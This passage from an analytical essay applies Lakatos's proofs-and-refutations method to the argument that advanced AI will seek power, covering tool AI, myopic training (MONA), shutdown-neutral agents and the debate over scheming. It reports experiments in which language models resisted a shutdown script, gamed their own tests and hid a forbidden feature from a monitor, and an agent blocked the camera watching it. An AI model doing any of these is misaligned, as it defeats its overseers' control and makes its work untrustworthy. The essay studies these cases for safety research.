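The system can keep a trader from exploiting these preferences if it never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, it might swap the malaria project and the $1,000 for the cancer project, then swap the cancer project for the malaria project alone, losing $1,000. The rule makes it refuse the second swap and keep the cancer project, which it doesn't consider worse than what it started with.

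A defender could reply that the system now acts *as if* it valued the cancer project at least as highly as the malaria project with the money, so a utility function fits its choices. One does, but we have already seen that any one series of choices fits some utility function. The defender would need to show that the same function predicts what the system does when somebody offers it the projects in a different order.

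### How strong is the pressure?

Grace accepts that coherence arguments show that there is "some pressure" on a system to become more like a utility maximiser. Her main point is that nobody knows how strong that pressure is. How quickly a particular system would change, and how far it would have to change to be dangerous, are empirical questions.

She imagines a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along the range might buy technology companies and build a mining empire to keep your room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, so she calls all real systems with goals "pseudo-agents". Humans may not be very far along the range themselves.

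Some systems reliably produce a result without looking for new ways to produce it. Grace describes a house-cleaning robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy for years, but there would be no pressure on it to become more coherent, because none of its rules would lead it to reason about improving itself.

Even a system that tries to correct itself may make little progress. Grace's fruit trader notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences form a cycle. In the example with the one-cent fees, someone exploiting this cycle would now make two cents per round instead of three. Grace suspects that most corrections would help more than this, but says she doesn't know.

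So the coherence argument gives us a reason to watch for systems becoming more goal-directed over time, but not to assume that every capable system will end up as a maximiser. Defenders of the argument from power-seeking need another answer to the proposed counterexamples. Their four main answers correspond roughly to different methods in Lakatos, although none of the writers here makes the comparison.

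### "That is not really advanced AI"

Denying that a system without goals is "advanced" is monster-barring if the word previously meant only "highly capable". A system that could design new medicines and prove hard theorems would be advanced by that standard, whether or not it had goals. Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning doesn't exclude a tool that produces excellent plans for someone else to carry out.

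Omohundro's case is less clear. He makes his claim about advanced systems "of any design", which seems to include tools. But Karnofsky points out that Omohundro's introduction defines an artificial intelligence as something that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro gave this definition in advance, so he didn't redefine a word to escape a counterexample, though readers can easily miss the definition. Anyone who quotes it to dismiss tool AI concedes that "any design" means "any design with goals".

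A better version of this reply is that a system without goals *couldn't* be very capable. Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky's argument that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because finding good answers among countless bad ones takes powerful optimisation. This is a factual claim, and it would be important if true. But a route planner also finds a good answer among countless bad ones, without any preference about where you go. Yudkowsky would have to show that harder problems require a different kind of search, one aimed at affecting the world as well as finding an answer.

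### "It is secretly an agent"

Someone who says that Google Maps is "really" an agent with the goal of displaying good routes is using monster-adjustment, as Rho did with the urchin. The redescription is harmless in itself, but it gives us no reason to expect Google Maps to resist shutdown or acquire more computers. If the only evidence for the hidden goal is that the theory requires one, the redescription also fails the third test, because no system could then count as lacking a goal.

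The reply is much stronger if it gives a reason to expect different behaviour. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, lists several ways a question-answering system could start to influence the world, such as manipulating its users into asking easy questions or making the world simpler so that its answers are more likely to be right. An honest predictor would do neither, so a hidden agent would behave in detectably different ways.

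Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this possibility in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* with a rule for training the predictor in Scientist AI. The rule allows training to reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its answers. If it predicted a bank failure and thereby caused one, it would get no credit for being right. They also label the data so that the predictor learns "this author wrote X" instead of "X is true". This should help it explain why people express certain goals without adopting those goals.

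They then try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. C is the most that training could multiply that proportion. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for doing so.

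Both claims are assumptions about real training, and C is the more doubtful, because something that training does reward could happen to go along with danger. The team suggest testing this by comparing predictors with similar scores and checking whether the signals that guide training also pick out the dangerous ones. Researchers can therefore investigate the hypothesis "it is secretly an agent", and if they found such a pattern, the redescription would be correct.

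### "Our claim covers only goal-directed systems"

This is lemma-incorporation. The defender accepts that a tool can be highly capable but points out that it has no goal for power to serve. The original argument assumed such a goal, so the defender restricts the claim to systems that have one. The restricted claim can still be tested, because we can investigate whether a system has goals before we know whether it seeks power. Bengio and colleagues accept this version of the claim. In their 2026 paper, they describe self-preservation and power-seeking as "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization", which is why they want a system without goals.

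Grace argues that "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. The kind of system that is clearly dangerous is close to a utility maximiser, because it takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goals. The kind that companies have an obvious reason to build only has to work towards a given objective without supervision. Such a system could make strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because that is not the sort of thing it does.

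Müller and Cannon made a similar complaint about "intelligence", and the remedy is the same, which is to state the condition that the argument uses. Here, the system must pursue its goal consistently enough to seek power in situations its designers never considered. This condition is stronger than "has a goal", so showing that it will hold is also harder.

### "People will turn such systems into agents"

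This reply concedes that tools are possible but predicts that they won't stay tools. Carlsmith's second premise, that there are strong incentives to build agentic planners, is one version. Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" gives another, though it is mostly people who will want the change. Because the reply makes a prediction about which systems will exist, it isn't one of Lakatos's methods for saving a theorem. If it is used only to dismiss tools as rare exceptions, it resembles exception-barring. It is most useful together with lemma-incorporation, because it tries to meet the fifth test by giving a reason to think that people will build the systems the restricted claim covers.

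The simplest reason to let a system act without human approval is that people are slow. Anti-lock brakes would be useless if they had to wait for the driver to respond, and Karnofsky overlooks such cases when he thinks practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Having a person read and approve every suggestion also costs money. Grace says the advantage of a goal-directed system is that it automates the high-level work of deciding what to do.

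Agents may also be better at finding things out. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive system must run experiments, search for information and adapt to what it finds. They reply that these steps can run in ordinary program code around the predictor, where people can inspect them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agentic program proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. This may well be a safer way to build an agent, but the whole system is still an agent, and Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of the surrounding program.

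Converting a tool into an agent would not be hard. Karnofsky's own description of a tool differs from that of an agent only in its last step. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, a program that gave the language model behind ChatGPT internet access and other abilities so that it could pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2025 the leading AI companies were focusing on general-purpose agents that could plan and act across almost any task.

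This is strong evidence that people will build agents, but it doesn't show how single-minded those agents will be. Drexler expects people to want AI systems that plan and act, and he counts such agents as AI services. But he thinks people have remarkably little incentive to build a risky agent that keeps transforming itself, since AI services could provide the same benefits. Karnofsky adds that anyone who rushed to release a powerful agent to beat their rivals would probably ignore safety research anyway, so he would rather rely on security measures to stop them.

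Grace sees incentives both for and against building goal-directed systems. If systems close to maximisers tend to do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also do many smaller things that their owners dislike. She observes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects companies to stop increasing autonomy once it would cause them more trouble than it is worth. But she expects them to go further than would be best for everybody, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

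## Myopic agents and agents that accept shutdown

A system can have goals and still lack the usual reasons to seek power. Myopic agents and agents that accept shutdown are more troublesome counterexamples than the idle superintelligence, because they could do useful work and researchers are trying to build them. The comparison of these cases to Lakatos's categories is again new.

### Three kinds of myopia

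"Myopic" can mean at least three things. Two involve an *episode*, one complete run of a task, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a customer.

- **Discounting later reward.** The agent gives a reward less weight the later it comes. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one percent of its face value. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.
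- **Caring only about the current episode.** Everything up to the end of the episode counts, and nothing after it does.
- **Ignoring one's own effect on later episodes.** A program that recommends songs could raise tomorrow's score by making its listeners' taste more predictable today. A program with this kind of myopia chooses today's songs as if tomorrow's listeners will be the same whatever it does. Bengio and colleagues want something similar when they refuse to reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

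An agent that discounts future rewards can still prefer a distant reward if it is large enough. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it would wait 50 steps for a reward 200 times as large as the one it could have now. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) contrasts this with a fixed horizon, which gives nearby rewards a high weight but guarantees that rewards beyond a certain step have no influence.

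An agent that cares only about the current episode can still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it will do worse if somebody switches it off halfway through. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment that may illustrate this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which was to keep asking for problems. Thorstad points out that the models had instructions to finish a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do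 anything but interrupt it, so their resistance can be explained without supposing that they had long-term ambitions.

### How impatience changes the fork

In the fork from the discussion of the convergence theorems, an agent could go left to X or right to a choice between Y and Z. Without discounting, right was best with probability 2/3. Now suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step and gets no reward at the junction on the right, so the rewards on that side start one step later. Going right is best only if γ times the larger of Y and Z is greater than X. X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is below any given number in that range is that number. The larger of Y and Z averages 2/3, so right is best with probability 2γ/3.

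| Discount factor γ | Probability that right is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 0% |

The tendency to go right vanishes when the discount factor γ is 0.75 and reverses when γ is lower. If X represents being switched off, an agent that impatient has a reason to accept shutdown under most goals.

But the reversal happens only if the agent earns no reward while it waits. If the junction pays a random reward like the other states, the probability that going right is best becomes 1/2 + γ/6. This matches a small example from Turner and colleagues, in which one path is best with probability (3 − γ)/6 and two others with probability (3 + γ)/12 each. Impatience then weakens the tendency to go right but doesn't reverse it, and the tendency disappears only when γ is 0. An AI system that had to stop work for a year to gather resources would be in the first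 situation, while one that could keep doing its job in the meantime would be closer to the second.

The companion theorem that holds at every discount rate covers neither version, because the right branch contains no copy of the path straight to X. Every path on the right passes through the junction first.

Rewards that tend to be high can also make an impatient agent give up its options. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which only one of two branches offers a later choice. When γ is 0.12 and high rewards are more common than low ones, the branch without a choice is best about 91% of the time, even though it gives the agent less power.

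### The word "farsighted"

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021, had the title *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* in an earlier version. "Farsighted" meant having a discount factor γ close to 1. The earlier version included a proof that there is no instrumental convergence when γ is 0, and its main conclusion was that "optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources".

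At least one prominent claim about convergence once had this condition in its title. This is a clear case of a stated condition, but probably not of lemma-incorporation, because the condition seems to have come from working through the mathematics rather than from a critic's counterexample.

Dropping the word from the title was defensible, since the main theorem still states that the agent doesn't discount and the companion theorem covers other discount rates. But the condition is easier to lose in a summary. Turner writes in his dissertation abstract that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation", without mentioning discounting. Delta kept the wording of his theorem while its meaning narrowed, whereas a reader who sees only Turner's summary will take the claim to be wider than the theorem.

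Other results have similar limits. Krakovna and Kramar's argument that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown also holds only if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, as Thorstad explains. Tarsney avoids discounting, but only by assuming that his agents care about how things end.

### Training without foresight

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent prepares a cheat now and collects the reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action's score has only two parts:

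score = immediate reward + approval

An overseer approves the agent's action according to how useful it looks for the future, without seeing how things turn out. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones.

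They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that bad programs could pass. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.
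- **Judging loan applications.** The same kind of model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. It described a teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. Changing the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate, but made no difference to the MONA model's.
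- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the coding experiment ten times and the loan experiment five times with each method. In the loan task, both methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the monitor alone could not have revealed which model was cheating.

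None of these tasks involves seeking power on a large scale. The box task comes closest, because the agent interferes with its own supervision to get a later reward. The experiments do support the lemma behind the argument, namely that if training gives an agent no credit for later rewards, the agent becomes less likely to follow plans that depend on them.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the coding task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems, and developed it for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

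### Goals an agent can finish

Making 1,000 paperclips is a bounded goal, like Sharadin's wish for a stick of gum, but a maximiser might never stop working on it. If it is 99.9% sure that it has made 1,000 paperclips, it could count them again with better cameras and more computers. As with the gum, the remaining benefit is tiny, at most a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of success, so it matters only to an agent with almost no other concerns.

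Designers could instead limit the agent's effort, for example by having it accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This removes the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't rule them out, because taking over a paperclip factory might also pass the threshold. Farquhar and colleagues mention a related proposal called quantilization, which replaces maximising with doing "fairly well" by some standard, but they object that it is hard to decide how well is well enough.

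### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses it if the agent does nothing, and that the agent can lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, its expected values are:

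- prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- leave alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Thornley proves, from six assumptions about how an agent chooses, that the agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running and try to cause shutdown if it prefers to be shut down. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the result and doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button itself.

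Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it values at −1,000, and will otherwise bring a benefit worth 20. Carrying on has an expected value of 9.8, so the agent carries on. If an urgent request raises its estimate of that chance to 5%, the expected value falls to −31, and it shuts down.

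Asking an agent to accept shutdown by warning it of a catastrophe works only if the agent counts a catastrophe for people as bad. An agent that cares only about the digits of pi would learn from the request that someone is about to press the button, and would try harder to stop them. Thorstad accepts that defenders could add the condition that the agent cares little about what people want. He thinks they would then have to argue for that condition, because the difficulty of making an AI do *everything* we want doesn't show that it will ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

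### Wanting shutdown, and not minding either way

In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) propose building AI systems whose final goal is to be shut down. Such a system could still be useful if people controlled the shutdown button and promised to press it once the system had finished a job. The system would value resources and survival only as means of getting switched off. Thornley's theorem suggests what could go wrong, since an agent that prefers being off will try to get the button pressed. It might do so by finishing its work, but it might also frighten people into switching it off.

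Another approach is to build agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent may prefer collecting two coins to collecting one in a five-step game, but it has no preference between any two-step game and any five-step game, however many coins each contains. Adding a coin to one of them doesn't make the agent prefer it, so, as with the malaria and cancer projects, having no preference differs from valuing the two equally. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent has a reason to interfere with the button.

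Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents with this aim, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could make the game longer by stepping on a button. The training reward was designed to discourage them from always choosing the same length. Two scores measured the results:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins expected at length l)

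Here P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as possible at whatever length it chooses. The trained agents scored close to 1 on both.

Thorstad thinks Usefulness fails to capture a serious loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game or two coins in a five-step game. An agent that always extends the game gets two coins, but a perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still score 1 for Usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

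The number of coins lost can be as large as you like, as Thorstad says, but with two lengths the neutral agent always gets at least half of what the better length offers. More importantly, some of this loss is intended. If stepping on the button stands for blocking a shutdown, people don't want the coins the agent could earn by stepping on it.

An agent that chooses between run lengths at random still blocks its shutdown half the time when it loses nothing by doing so. The hope is that an agent with no preference about run length won't go to any trouble to run for longer, but the scores don't establish this.

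### Three replies about what people will build

Defenders of the argument from power-seeking can accept all these agents as possible and still doubt that they will make AI safe.

A possible reply is that myopia makes a system less useful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. How much usefulness is lost depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval perfectly reflects the future value of each action, the myopic agent does as well as any agent could. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

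Training may also fail to produce the intended agent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate how short-sighted training can produce longer-horizon behaviour with the example of language models, which learn to predict one word at a time but can write coherent paragraphs. They say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. An agent might also take the first step of a long plan by accident, if that step earns an immediate reward.

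How worrying this is depends on how training carries over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its training, so we can infer nothing from its training about its rewards in states it has never visited. Thorstad answers that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. This is a good objection to treating all those reward functions as equally likely. But an agent that accepted shutdown during ordinary tasks might still treat a shutdown with much higher stakes as a different kind of case.

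A myopic system could also build or imitate a farsighted one. If you ask it for the best possible program to run your company, and it optimises only for your approval of its answer, it may write a program that plans decades ahead. It could also imitate a farsighted strategist in the same way that would turn Scientist AI into an agent. One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows a mild version of this. They gave each loan summary to a fixed model and based approval on that model's decision rather than on an overseer's judgement. Although the summarising model was trained to optimise only one step ahead, it learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary so that the fixed model would use it.

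These replies are predictions about what people will build and how it will behave, so they are relevant to the fifth test. They don't show that the original claim covered myopic agents.

### Which conditions come from the argument?

Someone might reply that a *truly* intelligent agent would care about the future. This is monster-barring if "intelligent" means skilled at prediction and planning, because that skill doesn't determine how far ahead an agent's goals extend. Someone else might say that a myopic agent does seek power, but only over the next second. This is monster-adjustment, and power-seeking in that sense gives us no reason to expect the agent to take over anything.

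Restricting the claim to agents with γ above 0.75 would be ad hoc. That threshold comes from one diagram with a junction that gives no reward, and it changes if the junction gives a reward. Adding "except for shutdown-seeking agents" would be exception-barring, and the exception would not cover agents that have no preference about how long they run.

Better conditions come from asking which step each case breaks:

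| Agent | Step that fails | Condition for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts heavily | Later benefits are worth a present cost | The agent gives enough weight to the time when power would pay off |
| Cares only about the current episode | The goal still matters after the episode | The goal extends beyond the episode, or power pays off within it |
| Ignores its effect on later episodes | The agent acts in order to change later results | The agent takes its own influence on later episodes into account |
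| Has a bounded goal | More resources keep helping | The remaining benefit outweighs the agent's other concerns |
| Seeks shutdown, or has no preference about it | Staying on is better by the agent's own standards | The agent prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on |

The first of these conditions concedes little, because Bostrom had already stated it as a lemma in his argument for survival. Critics who bring up a myopic agent therefore have a stronger case against summaries that omit the lemma than against the argument itself.

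### Turning a condition into a design target

In geometry, a condition such as "simple" limits which solids a theorem covers. Designers can also use the conditions in an argument about AI risk to decide what to change. If the argument needs an agent that gives weight to later rewards, they can try to train one that doesn't, as Farquhar and colleagues do. If it needs an agent that prefers to stay on, they can try to remove that preference, as Cullen and colleagues do. Designers can then use the critic's counterexample as a specification for a safer system and test whether a system meets the defender's condition.

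Lemma-incorporation is more useful to designers than monster-barring, because saying only that a myopic agent isn't "really" intelligent gives them nothing to work on.

Breaking one condition blocks only the argument that depends on it. A myopic agent could still do a lot of damage in one step, and an agent that accepts shutdown could do it before anyone shuts it down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous.

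A mistaken condition can also lead designers to work on the wrong problem. Thorstad warns that pessimistic diagnoses can lead them to accept a high "safety tax", meaning performance they sacrifice for safety. If an agent would shut down whenever someone clearly asked it to, designers would have little reason to make it neutral between all tasks of different lengths. Before sacrificing performance for that neutrality, they would need to know how the agent behaves when it understands the request and has something to gain by refusing.

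## Language models and the dispute over what was originally claimed

Language models became a counterexample without anyone intending it, unlike myopic agents and shutdown-seeking agents, which researchers designed to avoid particular dangers. Developers train language models to predict text and then adjust them to be helpful. By 2023 the best models gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, yet they showed little sign of wanting anything. Their grasp of human values seems to count against the claim that advanced AI will have goals people don't want, and their lack of wants seems to count against the claim that it will have goals at all. Defenders replied that critics had misread these claims or judged them too soon. None of the writers involved mentions Lakatos, so applying his terms to this dispute is new.

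### Understanding, specifying and caring

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, should have changed some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his view, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had expected human values to be much harder to specify.

He separates three things a developer might want. One is a system that *understands* human values, in that it can work out what people would approve of. Another is a *specification* of those values, a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. Understanding isn't enough to provide a specification, because a system that understood our values could lie about them or stay silent. The third is a system that *cares*, in that it acts to bring about the outcomes the function rates highly.

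Barnett agrees that nobody at the institute expected a superintelligence to lack an understanding of human values. He says they thought it was hard both to specify those values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 makes specifying them look much easier. If you ask it whether an outcome is good, it answers almost as reliably as an ordinary person, in words anyone can read. Developers could in principle use those answers as the specification. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

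The reply was that the problem all along had been making an AI care about human values. Barnett quotes Soares's recollection that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia and figure out what humans value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky replied similarly in May 2024, in a note he added to the top of one of his old essays.

### The older texts

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photo of her and set it to favour outcomes that put her farther from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every rule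 still allows other disasters, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In his 2024 note, he complains that people misrepresent the essay as a prediction that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He says the example isn't about AI at all, and that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters because all of it has to get into what an AI *wants*.

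Yudkowsky is right that the pump can't illustrate a superintelligence's failure to understand, because the pump doesn't understand anything. But the failure in the story is one of specification. You know what you want and can't write it down in a form the device can use. Barnett thinks GPT-4 eases this difficulty. If you could connect the pump to a system that rated each outcome as a sensible person would, you wouldn't need a separate rule against explosions.

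Other texts from before GPT-4 also contain both ideas:

- **Bensinger, 2013.** His essay has the title "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett points out that Bensinger's AI does care about something, namely the function its programmers gave it. The trouble is that they wrote this function before they fully understood human values.
- **Bostrom, 2014.** Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function that captures it. This is a problem of specification. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise another passage, about an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which tampers with their facial muscles. It knows that this isn't what anyone meant, but its goal is smiles.
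- **Soares, 2015.** Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, writes that understanding human intentions is not sufficient and that "the system must also be purposefully constructed to pursue them". He compares this with humans, who know what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. He also warns that formal specifications could fit human intentions poorly.
- **An essay from 2015.** A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) appealed to Hume to argue that "raw cognitive power" does not by itself prevent a bad outcome.
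- **Soares, 2017.** In a talk that Barnett quotes, Soares discusses the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty he mentions is that Mickey's instruction left out other things that Mickey cares about.

So the answer to "what did they originally claim?" differs from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Did the older texts make it? | Does GPT-4 count against it? |
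|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | No, and several deny it | Yes, but neither side held it |
| People would find it hard to specify human values in a usable form | Yes | Yes, at least for judgements as good as an ordinary person's |
| People would find it hard to make a system care about human values | Yes, by 2013 at the latest | Only weakly, since a system can give good answers without caring |

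### Was caring the original point?

Yudkowsky and Soares can defend the claim about caring as Pi defended Delta, by saying that they kept its original meaning and their critics stretched it. The evidence supports them on this point. Bensinger, Bostrom and Soares all stated the claim years before GPT-4 existed, so nobody invented it to exclude GPT-4.

The defence fails if it means that caring was the *only* hard part. Barnett isn't sure whether anyone at the institute holds this stronger view. If anyone does, Soares's 2017 talk contradicts it. He said then that most of the critical work was finding a good way for a system to learn values and correctly connecting the result to the part of the system that chooses actions. He later wrote that he had "long said" that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. Both remarks may have been sincere, but somebody who read only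 the later one wouldn't learn that specification had once seemed so important. This is a mild failure of the first test, which is whether people announce a change.

GPT-4 also exposed a hidden lemma about timing. Barnett guesses that the institute expected AI to master ordinary language only just before it became dangerous, too late for developers to use that mastery in specifying a goal. The argument needs something like this assumption, because if a machine that can judge outcomes arrives years before one that could take over, the programmers no longer have to write down human values by themselves. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability like GPT-4's so early, and called it "an update to some of our models of AI". Gamma wanted people to treat the cylinder in the same way, by accepting the case and then saying which assumption it refutes.

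How much the update matters depends on how hard it is to make a system care about human values. Suppose that things go well only if people both specify those values and make a system care about them. If the chance of each is 50%, the chance of both is 25%, and solving specification raises it to 50%. If the chance of getting a system to care is only 5%, solving specification raises the chance of both from 2.5% to 5%. Solving specification doubles the chance in each case, but it adds 25 percentage points in the first and 2.5 in the second. Barnett and Soares could therefore agree completely about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it is good news.

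They also disagree about how good a specification has to be. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than an ordinary person's, and points out that the burning-building essay was about capturing the judgements "you would make". But a function that rates ordinary cases well may give bad ratings when a machine searches for whatever scores highest. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give an example of this, though they use it to make a different point. A hospital's software generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope expect that, with enough plans, the software will choose something absurd, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. So Barnett's opponents can reasonably ask for a specification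 that survives this kind of search. This demand isn't new, since the pump also finds extreme outcomes that no human rescuer would consider.

A year after his post, Barnett said he had been careless with his language and restated his main idea without relying on what the institute had meant. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme. Language models instead usually do what the user intended. This version is easier to test because it is about how systems behave.

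### Counting the ways training could go wrong

A second dispute concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith had described a counting argument for expecting it. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well. "More" possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

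Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody that has the same structure. In their example, a neural network is trained on 992 examples to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is 19,999 to the power 99,999,008. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The network learns to add, although the counting argument implies that it should memorise its examples and fail on almost all the other problems.

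An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope cite, shows that networks can represent the bad functions, contrary to what a defender might suspect. The researchers rewarded a network for failing on new data, and produced versions that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks are often very close to the good one, but ordinary training avoids them.

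The addition network is a local counterexample. It refutes the step from "there are more of these" to "training will probably produce one of these", as Garfinkel's aeroplane windows did, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Belrose and Pope conclude that, without this kind of reasoning, there is "very little reason left" to worry about scheming. But a better step, such as one based on evidence about which goals training favours, may be enough to repair the argument. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind themselves. For example, they say networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, which they think counts against scheming because a schemer must change its behaviour suddenly when it notices that it could escape.

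Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some account of why it won't. Belrose and Pope reply that people could have said the same about memorising, and would have been wrong. One reader answered that memorising was a real problem until researchers learned, through a lot of work, to avoid it, and that nobody yet knows how to avoid scheming.

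The two cases also differ in a way that favours Carlsmith. A network that has only memorised its examples does badly on new ones, whereas a schemer would deliberately do well on them. Tests can therefore show us that networks rarely just memorise, but success on ordinary tests gives no similar assurance about schemers. Even so, the hazy argument is a reason to investigate rather than an estimate of risk.

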